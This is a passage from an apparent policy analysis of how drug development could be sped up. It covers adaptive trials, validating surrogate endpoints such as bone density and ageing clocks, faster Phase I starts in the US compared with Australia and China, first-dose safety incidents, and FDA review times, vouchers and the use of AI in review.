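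The draft says adaptive designs have "high potential" to speed up drug development. It treats a well-planned early look at the data as a fairly minor complication, but says sponsors should limit the number and complexity of changes in trials meant to support approval. Sponsors also need a "clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design, including a comparison with simpler alternatives.

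Drug companies object to that last demand. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they generally praised the draft but complained that an adaptive trial seems to take more effort to justify than an ordinary fixed trial. They have a point, because a fixed trial that is too small or tests the wrong dose also wastes years. But some extra scrutiny is reasonable, since a badly planned adaptive trial can make a useless drug look effective.

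The FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods is also a draft, published in January 2026. According to the agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the guidance covers trials that rely on these methods for their main conclusion and includes advice on borrowing information from earlier trials and choosing the standard for success. In its announcement, the FDA said the methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to enrol.

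## Can early measurements replace slow outcomes?

Even in an adaptive trial, researchers have to wait for the outcome they are measuring. Surrogate endpoints, such as bone density in place of fractures, can shorten that wait by years, but only if a drug's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on patients. Researchers need results from many completed trials to establish that.

### When a good predictor misleads

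People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors hoped that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would prevent some of those deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the idea. The researchers first gave patients the drugs, then randomised only those in whom the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate for the risk of sudden death.

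After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger.

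Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis failed in a different way. It raised bone density without reducing fractures. Denser bone is usually stronger, but fluoride also changed the chemistry of bone and made it more brittle, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) explains.

In both cases the surrogate predicted the outcome well in patients who weren't taking the drug. For a surrogate to be trustworthy, the size of a drug's effect on it should also predict the size of the drug's effect on the outcome. One trial provides only one data point on that relationship, however many patients it has.

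### Testing a surrogate across trials

The best worked example is bone mineral density (BMD). Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, pooled the records of 122,235 people from 22 placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip BMD rose on the drug than on placebo, and how much the drug reduced fractures. They then plotted one against the other and fitted a line, giving more weight to trials that had measured the effect on fractures more precisely.

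The two results that matter are r² and the "surrogate threshold effect". The first, r², is the share of the variation in fracture reduction between trials that the differences in density account for. It ranges from 0, where the change in density doesn't help predict a drug's effect on fractures, to 1, where it predicts the effect perfectly. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain in density that would let researchers predict, with 95% confidence, that a new drug prevents fractures.

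| Type of fracture | r² with density measured at 12 months | r² at 24 months (95% interval) | Gain over placebo needed at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| Outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |

Suppose a new drug raises hip bone density by 2% more than placebo over two years. That gain predicts fewer spinal fractures, but it is too small to predict fewer hip fractures, so even a company that had proved the gain would not know whether its drug prevents broken hips.

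Researchers often treat an r² above 0.65 as a sign of a strong surrogate. This is only a convention, and IFP points out that diastolic blood pressure, a well-established surrogate for stroke, has an r² of just 0.58. The wide intervals in the table are a bigger worry. They are wide because the 22 trials, despite including more than 120,000 patients, provide at most 22 points on the graph.

The link could also fail for a new type of drug, as it did for fluoride. Of the 22 trials, 17 tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) reports that results from the other five broadly fitted the same pattern. That is reassuring, but five trials are not many, and people hope AI will find drugs with new mechanisms.

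Even an excellent surrogate for benefit can miss harm. In this analysis, Merck's odanacatib reduced fractures by about as much as its effect on bone density predicted, but the company abandoned the drug because of strokes. Measuring bone density could not have revealed the strokes, and a trial of a few hundred women would probably have been too small to reveal them.

### How much time do surrogates save?

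Measuring bone density saves time because every woman in the trial provides data, whereas a fracture count depends on the few who break a bone. Suppose a drug raises density by two percentage points more than placebo, and the changes in individual women have a standard deviation of four points. The sample-size formula for comparing averages gives 168 women, compared with about 6,600 for a three-year fracture trial. In practice a sponsor would enrol more, partly to collect enough safety data.

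The best available figure for drugs in general comes from a regression by Brown and colleagues. Clinical development took 9.1 years for a typical new drug, and accelerated approval was associated with 3.0 fewer years (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5). Breakthrough status was associated with less than half that reduction.

We can't conclude that accelerated approval caused the whole difference, because the FDA reserves this route for serious diseases with an unmet need, and sponsors can use it only if a plausible early endpoint exists. Many of these drugs might have moved quickly anyway. Brown and colleagues adjusted for other FDA programmes, but a regression can't fully account for how well each drug worked or how fast the disease progressed. They also studied only drugs that won approval, so the estimate leaves out candidates that looked good on a surrogate and then failed.

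The measured time also stops at accelerated approval, when the company still has to prove that the drug helps. The leukaemia drug blinatumomab got accelerated approval in December 2014 and full approval in July 2017, more than two and a half years later. Accelerated approval therefore moves much of the wait for proof to after the drug goes on sale. Patients benefit during that wait if the drug works, but otherwise they are taking a useless or harmful drug.

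### When the proof doesn't arrive

The law sets a lower standard for accelerated approval than for ordinary approval. The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, so nobody needs to have tested it across many trials. Regulators also accept some early outcomes that matter in themselves as substitutes for later ones.

In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, based on an early measurement. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) recounts that the original trial found fewer births before 37 weeks. The agency judged that this was reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check. That trial, with nearly four times as many women, found no significant effect on the babies' health or on premature births.

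The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. All 15 voting advisers said the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and 13 said the evidence did not show that Makena prevented premature birth. Approval ended on 6 April 2023, according to FDA (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced out a drug it had approved on promising early data. In earlier cases, companies had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made its intentions clear.

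Makena failed for a different reason than the drugs in CAST. Premature birth may still be a good guide to babies' health, but the drug didn't prevent it in the larger trial. The company argued that the women in that trial were at lower risk, but the FDA's reviewers looked for groups who had benefited and found none. The first result may have been luck, which using a surrogate doesn't protect against. For 12 years, women took a drug whose side effects include blood clots and depression.

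*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Only 20 of these uses (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or improve their quality of life. The FDA had given regular approval to 29 (63%), including at least nine without that evidence. Ten were no longer approved, and seven still had unfinished trials after a median of 6.3 years.

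The FDA disputes this pessimistic reading. A spokesperson quoted by BioSpace said that "the overwhelming majority of products have shown clinical benefit in confirmatory trials". Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions to regular approval among drugs that entered the programme from 2013 to 2023. The agency relied on longer survival in 19 cases. In 28 cases, more than half, it again relied on a surrogate. In 21 of those, the surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and in the other seven it was how many tumours shrank. The remaining drug got regular approval even though its confirmatory trial had failed.

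A drug that hasn't been shown to extend survival may still do so. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), patients with slow-growing cancers often go on to other treatments, which makes the drug's effect on survival harder to measure, and Cliff recommends collecting better data on these patients' quality of life. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022, reports that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival.

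Waiting for proof can also deprive patients of drugs that would extend their lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what Medicare patients gained by getting cancer drugs before confirmatory trials finished. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people used 90 such treatments and gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total. That averages about five months each, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs that had not been shown to extend life. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

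These estimates come from a model that extrapolates survival from trial results to Medicare patients, but they suggest that accelerated approval has been very valuable for a few drugs and of very little value for most. A regulator that could identify those few drugs in advance would capture most of the gain at far lower cost, but if it could do so reliably, it would have little need for confirmatory trials.

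### Twelve years for a familiar measurement

Regulators can avoid some of this uncertainty by accepting only surrogates that researchers have tested across trials. For bone density, that took 12 years, even though doctors had measured it routinely since the 1980s and the necessary trials had already finished.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Academics set up SABRE, a project to test bone density as an endpoint |
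| 2018 | They finish pooling the main data and send the FDA a letter of intent |
| 2022 | The FDA accepts their full plan |
| March 2024 | The FDA says it will decide by January 2025 |
| July 2025 | The FDA lets one company, Entera Bio, use density in its pivotal trial |
| 19 December 2025 | The FDA accepts density for other companies' trials |

The team spent most of roughly the first five years obtaining old data. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that the team collected data from 52 trials with 160,000 patients from about 15 companies. Companies were generally willing to share, but some datasets had changed owners through mergers, and the team had to track them down. Lawyers then had to agree on terms for each transfer.

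IFP adds that the researchers did this alongside their ordinary jobs, on about $2 million in total, some of it from the National Dairy Council. Dennis Black, one of the leaders, said hiring more people to handle the data would have sped up the work. Drug companies had little reason to pay for that, because once the FDA accepts a surrogate, competitors can use it for free.

The regulatory process took the other seven years. SABRE was the first project to take a surrogate endpoint through a programme that Congress had created in 2016, so neither SABRE nor the FDA had an example to follow. Some caution was reasonable, because companies had used density as an endpoint until the fluoride result discredited it in the 1990s, and its link with hip fractures is still fairly weak. It is harder to defend the FDA for missing its own deadline by 11 months, or for letting one company go ahead while everyone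 else waited.

The FDA accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as an endpoint for women with postmenopausal osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture (FDA 2025). Entera Bio (2026) has since announced that the FDA will accept a 12-month measurement for its pill, EB613. The company plans to start a single trial of about 750 women in late 2026 and report results in the second half of 2028. A trial that measured fractures instead, starting at the same time, would probably have results in 2031 or later.

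Other companies may not get the same terms. EB613 contains teriparatide, which Eli Lilly has sold as an injection since 2002, and Entera can use the injection's record to support its application. A drug with a new mechanism has no such record. Bone density also predicts fractures less well when measured at 12 months than at 24.

### Why companies prefer quick trials

A good surrogate can also affect which drugs companies develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials from 2011. One tested a drug for cancer that had spread and took three years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and took 18 years, because most of those patients live for many years. A company paid for the short trial, and the US government paid for the long one.

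Patents help explain why. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for one when they discover a drug, not when they start selling it. If nothing else took any time, a company would have 17 years of patent-protected sales after the three-year trial but only two after the 18-year one. Managers who care too much about the next few years would make the problem worse.

The economists then looked at cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 were for cancers that had spread, where the five-year survival rate was about 10%. About 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, where the rate was about 70%, and only around 500 were for prevention.

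Early cancers might be harder to treat with new drugs, which could explain that pattern. To check, the economists looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts surrogates, so trials can be short even when patients survive for a long time. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. Most of them are blood cancers, where doctors can judge a treatment from blood counts. According to Teslo, the FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment.

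Blood cancers also differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how easily researchers can take samples, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. But Budish and colleagues also found that private funders preferred short trials more strongly than public funders did, as one would expect if patents or impatience were responsible. They roughly estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long development times kept companies from doing some research.

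### Could AI find better surrogates?

Teslo suggests that AI could help by identifying promising markers, analysing data from many trials together and modelling how an early change leads to a later outcome. For example, a model might find a pattern in bone scans that predicts fractures better than bone density does. AI could also do much of the tedious work of matching records from different companies, but the companies' lawyers would still have to agree to share them.

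The shortage of trials is harder to overcome. Suppose a disease has had ten large trials, and an AI tests 10,000 markers that are unrelated to whether drugs work. About 50 would reach an r² of 0.65 by chance. The better AI gets at proposing markers, the more of these false leads researchers will have to rule out. They can do that only with trials the AI hasn't used, and for a slow disease each new trial takes years.

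For some diseases, researchers can't yet find out whether a surrogate tracks the benefits of drugs, because they need some drugs that work to test it. If every drug for a disease has failed, the trials can show which markers are misleading, but not which ones would predict that a drug works.

### Biomarkers of ageing

Ageing combines all these difficulties and is also where a good surrogate would save the most time. The leading candidates are "epigenetic clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical tags on the DNA in a blood sample. Researchers build them by training machine-learning models to predict people's age, health or risk of death.

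A trial of the imaginary drug that halves the rate of ageing would need about 3,000 people for ten years if it counted deaths. After one year, a perfect clock would show the treated group as six months younger than the placebo group. If the changes in people's readings had a standard deviation of two years, a trial would need only about 670 people to detect that difference and could report nine years sooner.

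Nobody knows whether existing ageing clocks can replace slow outcomes. DO-HEALTH, a European trial, tested omega-3 supplements in people aged 70 and over. In 2025 its researchers reported that three years of supplements had slowed ageing by roughly three to four months on several clocks, in a subgroup of 777 participants. But the trial's main results, published in 2020, had shown no significant improvement in physical performance, cognition or fractures. The clocks may have picked up a real benefit that was too small for the other measures to detect, or a chemical change that makes no difference to health.

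An ageing clock that accurately predicts death in untreated people may still not show whether a drug extends life. Extra heartbeats also predicted death, but they were not a reliable substitute for it in drug trials. Researchers could test bone density as a substitute for fractures by comparing 22 trials in which drugs had reduced fractures by different amounts. No drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so researchers cannot make the same comparison for ageing clocks.

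Researchers could get a partial answer from old trials of statins or blood pressure drugs, if someone kept blood samples from before and after treatment. They could measure the clocks in those samples and check whether the drugs that prevented the most deaths also slowed the clocks the most. AI would be useful for this, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for more deaths. But those drugs mainly prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a clock that tracked their benefits might still be misleading for a drug that works differently, as bone density was for fluoride.

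Properly testing the ageing clocks would require trials of drugs aimed at ageing itself. If ten such trials began at once, each with 3,000 people, they could provide the first real test in about ten years. The trials would need more people or more time if the drugs were weaker than the hypothetical one, and if none of the drugs worked, researchers would have to start again.

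## Could the first human trials start sooner?

American companies could probably give many new drugs to their first volunteers several months sooner without putting those volunteers at greater risk. The FDA's formal review of an IND takes only 30 days, so most of the time saved would have to come from the preparation before it and the hospital paperwork after it.

### What a company does before the first dose

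Suppose the imaginary osteoporosis drug is a pill. Once chemists choose a molecule, the company makes a batch pure enough to give to animals and later to people. Toxicologists usually give it every day to two species, one of them a rodent, for at least as long as the volunteers will take it. They look for the highest dose that does no harm, because that sets the limit for the first human dose.

If rats tolerate 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, toxicologists first divide by 6.2, because small animals generally clear drugs faster for their weight than people do. That gives about 8 mg/kg. They then divide by at least 10 for safety, so a 70 kg volunteer would start on no more than about 56 mg. If the second species is more sensitive, they start from its figure instead.

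The company must also show that the drug is pure and won't break down during the trial. It can ask the FDA for a "pre-IND meeting" to find out whether its planned data will be enough. Then it files the IND, gets an ethics board's approval and signs a contract with each hospital. Most of the durations below come from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), in which the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out its plan for faster early trials. The first row comes from Paul and colleagues.

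| Step | Time | What can happen alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests and preparation for human trials | About a year | Manufacturing, once there is a first batch |
| Waiting for a pre-IND meeting | Up to 60 days | Animal tests and manufacturing |
| Requesting that meeting to filing the IND | 380 days on average | Includes the wait above and often much of the animal testing |
| FDA's review of the IND | 30 days | Ethics review and contracts |
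| Ethics approval and contracts | Up to 13 months after the review | Everything after the first draft of the trial plan |

The 380 days is an average across very different projects, with a range of almost 700 days. The 13 months is an upper limit. The US National Cancer Institute recommends that hospitals get a trial ready to open within 90 days, but HHS cites data showing that some hospitals take well over 160 days.

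The FDA can't review animal results that don't exist yet, and nobody may take the drug until the agency's 30-day review ends or it gives permission sooner. An ethics board could read the draft plan during those 30 days, though some boards wait until the FDA has finished.

The next table shows how much time overlapping would save if a company took 380 days to file and the ethics board and hospital took another 160. The last row uses the lower end of HHS's estimate that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the data a Phase I trial needs.

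| Change | Days from meeting request to first dose |
|---|---|
| None | 570 |
| FDA reviews the IND in 15 days | 555 |
| Ethics approval and contracts take 90 days | 500 |
| Ethics approval and contracts finish when the FDA does | 410 |
| The company also cuts six months of preparation | About 230 |

A faster FDA review barely helps. Even abolishing it would save less than half as much as getting hospitals to meet the 90-day standard.

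### How Australia and China do it

Most early trials in Australia need only an ethics committee's approval. The company then notifies the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which can inspect or stop the trial but doesn't review the science again before it begins. Some of the riskiest products, such as certain genetically modified cells, go through a separate scheme in which the regulator examines the data first.

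HHS says Australian trials can start within 70 days of a company submitting its final plan, with approval taking 21 to 28 days and hospitals ready in 6 to 12 weeks. Twelve weeks is 84 days, so the 70-day figure can't cover the slowest hospitals. The American figure of 380 days isn't directly comparable because it is measured from a much earlier point. From a final plan, the American company in the example above would need 190 days, 30 for the FDA and 160 for everything else, so Australia is about four months faster. Teslo, who wants the US to adopt a similar scheme, says Australian sites start dosing about twice as fast, but that estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

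Companies also go to Australia for its generous tax refunds on research, so its popularity doesn't show how much the lighter rules matter. Insilico first gave rentosertib to volunteers there.

China used to make companies wait for explicit permission to start a trial, but in 2018 it began letting trials proceed if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. In September 2025 it introduced a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs. Thirty working days is about six weeks, so the FDA's 30 calendar days are quicker. But HHS reports that China also makes applicants commit to starting their trial within 12 weeks of applying, a deadline a company can't meet unless it arranges its hospital early.

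Chinese researchers can use a more flexible route to start their own small trials of some newer treatments, including cell and gene therapies. HHS says comparable American trials might take years to start, though it concedes that the Chinese route involves tradeoffs in oversight and quality control.

### Two years against nine months

In his August 2026 article for the FDA, Mikhail wrote that Phase I trials that "may take up to two years to complete" in the United States take nine months in China. The American figure is for a slow trial, while the Chinese one sounds like it is for a typical trial. When the FDA announced its new pilot programme in September, it repeated the two-year figure but said only that China and Australia were "much faster" (FDA, 2026).

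Independent figures make the American half of the claim plausible. Paul and colleagues allowed 1.5 years for Phase I, and the orphan disease study cited earlier gave 2.3. The nine-month figure is harder to check. A briefing from the law firm Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), gives about 380 days for the US and 220 for China, but the American figure matches HHS's average for the time from requesting a pre-IND meeting to filing. If the Chinese figure covers the same steps, China saves about five months before a trial begins, but these figures don't measure how long the trial itself takes.

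It is also sometimes unclear which two years people mean. Nguyen says in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing* that it often takes two years to get from the pre-IND meeting to the *start* of Phase I. That fits HHS's figures of 380 days, 30 days and 13 months, which add up to a little over two years.

A fair comparison would match trials by disease and size, because a trial in healthy volunteers can finish in months, while a cancer trial has to find patients who have run out of other treatments. China may well be faster even in a matched comparison, because its biggest hospitals treat so many patients. But American officials have a reason to choose the most alarming numbers, since they are trying to win trials back from China, whose share of the world's Phase I trials passed the US share in 2021.

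### The American response

HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. The FDA has since opened a telephone line for questions about Phase I and published a list of common misunderstandings about manufacturing data. It is also considering a rule that would make all the hospitals in a trial rely on one ethics board, as most federally funded research already does. At present, dozens of boards may each review the same document. The rule would help large trials more than a Phase I trial at a single clinic.

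Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) describes most of HHS's announcement as proposals, draft guidance, requests for information and voluntary pilots, none of which is binding law.

HHS estimates that the whole operation could halve the time needed for clinical trials in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Halving clinical development would save four or five years. The FDA estimates that its early-stage changes would save 6 to 12 months, but much of that time would be saved before the first human test and so wouldn't shorten clinical development.

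The most concrete part is the Expedited IND Pilot (separate from the FDA's proposed pilot of AI in early trials). Each company works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research organisation, which advises it on animal tests, manufacturing and the trial plan. The company can show the FDA each part when it is ready, instead of raising every question at one meeting. The FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) stresses that the institutions only advise and the agency still decides whether a trial may begin.

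The 30-day clock starts when the last part arrives, although the FDA may give permission sooner. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, reports that officials expect some of the biggest time savings to come from ethics review and contracts, which should be nearly complete when the agency clears the trial. They also said they would "stay true" to advice given along the way. Normally, FDA advice at this stage is non-binding, and a company that relies on it can still face new demands later.

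Companies and institutions applied in pairs. The FDA wanted a mix of company sizes and types of treatment, and mentioned cancer, rare diseases, and cell and gene therapies as areas of interest. It preferred companies with much of their preparation still to do, since the pilot can't save time that a company has already spent. Applications opened on 15 September and closed on 30 October, and Nguyen reports that the FDA aims to choose the participants by 18 December. It will be some time before anyone knows whether the pilot works.

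The FDA plans to judge the scheme by the quality of applications, the number of clinical holds and the time to first dosing. That will be difficult with a small group of companies that volunteered. They may be unusually well organised, and the FDA may give them more attention than it could give every company.

The MRCT Center, a Harvard-affiliated research centre, supports the aim but warns in its *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) that the scheme could add cost, complexity and conflicts of interest. The worry about conflicts of interest seems justified, because the FDA expects companies to pay the institutions directly after the pilot, and an adviser that wants repeat business may hesitate to tell a client that its drug isn't ready. Industry groups have asked for clearer guidance on what the institutions should do, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's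 expedited IND pilot*.

### Delays that companies cause themselves

Some companies send the FDA more than six months of data on a drug's stability when the trial will last only a few weeks. Others describe the manufacturing process they hope to use for commercial sale, years before they know whether they will have a drug to sell. Once trials begin, companies often change the trial plan, which can mean more reviews. HHS cites a study that found 45% of such changes were at least partly avoidable.

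Faster regulatory review can't fix a sponsor's poor planning. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, an AI company that works on clinical trials, says regulatory speed "does not necessarily equate to scientific success" and that sponsors often design trials poorly. QuantHealth stands to gain if sponsors agree, but HHS's figure supports Beca's point.

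Companies collect excess data partly because the FDA's requirements are unclear, but the extra preparation still usually takes more time than it saves. Suppose extra studies take six months and a clinical hold would delay the trial by a year. The studies save time on average only if they reduce the chance of a hold by more than 50 percentage points, and holds aren't nearly common enough for that. But a small company with one drug may run the extra studies anyway because it fears that a hold would scare off its investors. Clearer rules would help such a company more than a faster review would.

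### Doing without animal tests

In 2022 Congress removed the legal requirement to test drugs in animals before testing them in people. Companies can now propose alternatives, including computer models and lab-grown human cells, but they still have to persuade the FDA that the first dose is safe. For some drugs, the FDA is willing to accept tests in one species instead of two. HHS lists three draft guidelines from December 2025 to May 2026 that would reduce animal testing further.

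The time saved before the first human dose is likely to be modest. All the preparation between choosing a molecule and testing it in people takes only about a year, so even abolishing animal tests would save less than a year. If manufacturing the drug took nine months and the animal tests took six months during that time, abolishing the tests might save almost nothing.

The December 2025 draft on antibodies would let many companies drop six-month studies in monkeys. Companies usually run those studies while the early human trials are under way, so dropping them would spare many monkeys and save a lot of money, but the first human dose would not come any sooner.

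Better tests could save much more time by predicting which drugs will fail. If animal tests miss as many serious side effects as Filipova and colleagues suggest, even an imperfect replacement could be an improvement. It would still have to cover the whole body. Liver cells on a chip can show that a drug poisons the liver, but not that it raises blood pressure.

### Why early trials matter more than their length suggests

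Starting Phase I a year sooner shortens a 13.5-year path to market by only about 7%. That year matters much more to a team that needs results from people before it can design a better drug. It also matters more for AI models, which Teslo argues need human data to improve.

Suppose AI can design a molecule in half a year, the company then takes 570 days to give the first human dose, and Phase I takes 1.5 years. Each round of designing and testing takes about 3.6 years, so the company can complete two rounds in a decade. If it gave the first dose in 230 days instead, it could complete three. If Phase I also took only nine months, it could complete five.

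Early results matter to investors as well, and the FDA notes that they unlock the money for later trials.

AI could learn only so much from this, because Phase I trials in healthy volunteers seldom show whether a drug treats a disease. Companies also tend to keep the detailed results to themselves, so faster trials might improve each company's private dataset without adding to a shared one. To get the benefit Teslo hopes for, researchers would have to measure more in each trial and share what they found.

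### When the first dose goes wrong

In March 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Within roughly 90 minutes, the men became seriously ill as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory proteins. All six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg of the antibody. The usual calculation, which divides a monkey's dose by 3.1 and then by 10, would have allowed a first human dose of 1.6 mg/kg. The German company TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, about a sixteenth of that, but it was still far too high. Scientists later found that one type of immune cell reacts to the antibody in people but lacks the antibody's target in those monkeys. Human blood cells did react in the laboratory, but only when researchers fixed the antibody to a surface, so a test on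 human cells could also have missed the danger.

In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, were taking daily doses of BIA 10-2474, a pill from the Portuguese company Bial. One man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The next morning, staff gave the other five men in his group another dose. The man in hospital died, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. More than 80 people had already taken the drug, mostly at lower doses, without serious harm.

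A national regulator and an ethics committee had approved both trials, so these cases are weak evidence that a second reviewer prevents disasters. The safeguards that would have helped most would have taken little time. If the London doctors had treated one man and waited a day, the other five would have escaped harm. In Rennes, an overnight pause would have spared the other volunteers at least one dose. In 2007, European regulators responded to the London trial with guidance that favours staggered dosing and, for risky drugs, starting from the smallest dose likely to have any effect. When another company later tested the same antibody, it started with a dose a thousand times smaller, and no volunteer had a similar reaction.

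A national regulator has one advantage over a hospital's ethics board because it sees confidential data from many companies. After the death in Rennes, the FDA checked its records on related drugs, which no ethics board could have done, and concluded that the drugs didn't pose the same risk.

Teslo would keep the FDA's advance review for high-risk products, such as new kinds of gene therapy, and let most conventional small-molecule drugs start after ethics approval and notification. But BIA 10-2474 would probably have looked low-risk, because it was a small molecule and other companies had already safely tested drugs against the same target. If an American company's hospital needs five months to get ready, skipping the FDA's review would save a month at most, and nothing if the hospital prepared during the review.

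## Could approval need less evidence or a shorter review?

A regulator could approve drugs sooner by reviewing applications faster or by asking for less evidence. Faster review could save about a year at most. Asking for less evidence could save more time for some drugs, but about two-thirds of new drugs in the US are already approved on a single pivotal trial.

### How long does the FDA take to decide?

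The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. It gives priority to drugs that would be a significant improvement for a serious condition. For a drug with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the full wait is about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority review.

If a drug takes ten years from its first human test to approval and the last year is a standard review, an instant review would reduce the total to nine. The FDA has already cut most of the time it could from reviews. OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) reports that review times have fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Meanwhile, the average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

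Brown and colleagues estimated that priority status cut the review by 103 days (95% interval 19 to 187), but they could not detect any effect on total clinical development time. Failing the first review added an estimated 829 days. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong. The company may then have to fix its factory or even run another trial before applying again.

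So avoiding a failed first review saves about eight times as much time as priority status does. If the FDA cut four months from its reviews by asking companies fewer questions, more applications might fail. The gain would disappear once the chance of failure had risen by about 14 percentage points (120 days ÷ 829 days).

The FDA can review drugs much faster than its review-time goals require. It approved the chemotherapy drug cabazitaxel in 78 days in 2010 and blinatumomab in 75 days in 2014.

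### Vouchers for a two-month review

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises a decision within one to two months. An older kind of voucher, created by Congress, only shortens the review goal from ten months to six. Companies can sell the older vouchers, and Brown and colleagues note that they have sold for $100 million or more, or nearly $1 million for each day saved. Companies can't sell the new vouchers, but at the same price per day, cutting a review from ten months to two would be worth about $200 million to a company.

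According to Fierce Biotech's *Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil*, the drugs approved under the programme include Eli Lilly's GLP-1 pill Foundayo and a Regeneron gene therapy for a rare form of deafness. The maker of daraxonrasib, the pancreatic cancer drug, also held a voucher. The FDA approved that drug 50 months after its first human dose, but only four months after the main trial result. Approving it on the day of the result would have shortened the 50 months by 8%.

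Critics worry more about how the FDA chooses who gets a voucher. Fierce Biotech reports that three companies developing psychedelic drugs received vouchers after President Trump had been in contact with the podcaster Joe Rogan, and that the programme has raised fears of corruption and political influence. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a letter in which Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, explained that experts advise on each drug but the commissioner or a delegate makes the final choice. He added that a voucher does not lower the standard of evidence.

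Even with that reassurance, one official can give a company a benefit worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, under criteria as loose as "national priority". Reviewers who drop other work for a voucher drug may also delay drugs without vouchers, in which case some of the time saved for one group of patients is lost by another.

### Could AI speed up the review?

The FDA began using AI in its reviews in May 2025, according to OpenAI. RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the agency has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI. An application can run to many thousands of pages, so a tool that finds the right table or an inconsistency could save reviewers a lot of work. It would help less with the rest of the review, which includes inspecting factories, waiting for the company to answer questions and judging whether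 a drug's benefits justify its harms.

AI might save more time if companies used it to find problems before they applied, though no software could fix an application for a drug that doesn't work. If it lowered the chance of failing the first review by ten percentage points, it would shorten the average review by 83 days, almost as much as priority status does.

Faster reading will also matter more if Amodei is right that AI will overload the pipeline with new drugs. An FDA that received twice as many applications might need AI just to keep reviews at ten months.

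The agency is also running a pilot with AstraZeneca and Amgen to follow trials in real time. Normally its reviewers wait for staff to clean the data and for the company to write the application. Rentosertib's schedule, for example, allows ten months from the end of the last patient's treatment to approval. Reviewers who read the data during the trial could remove much of that wait.

The drawback is that someone at the FDA might learn the early results while patients were still joining the trial. The agency could avoid this with the safeguards used in adaptive trials, such as pooled data or an independent committee.

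### One pivotal trial instead of two

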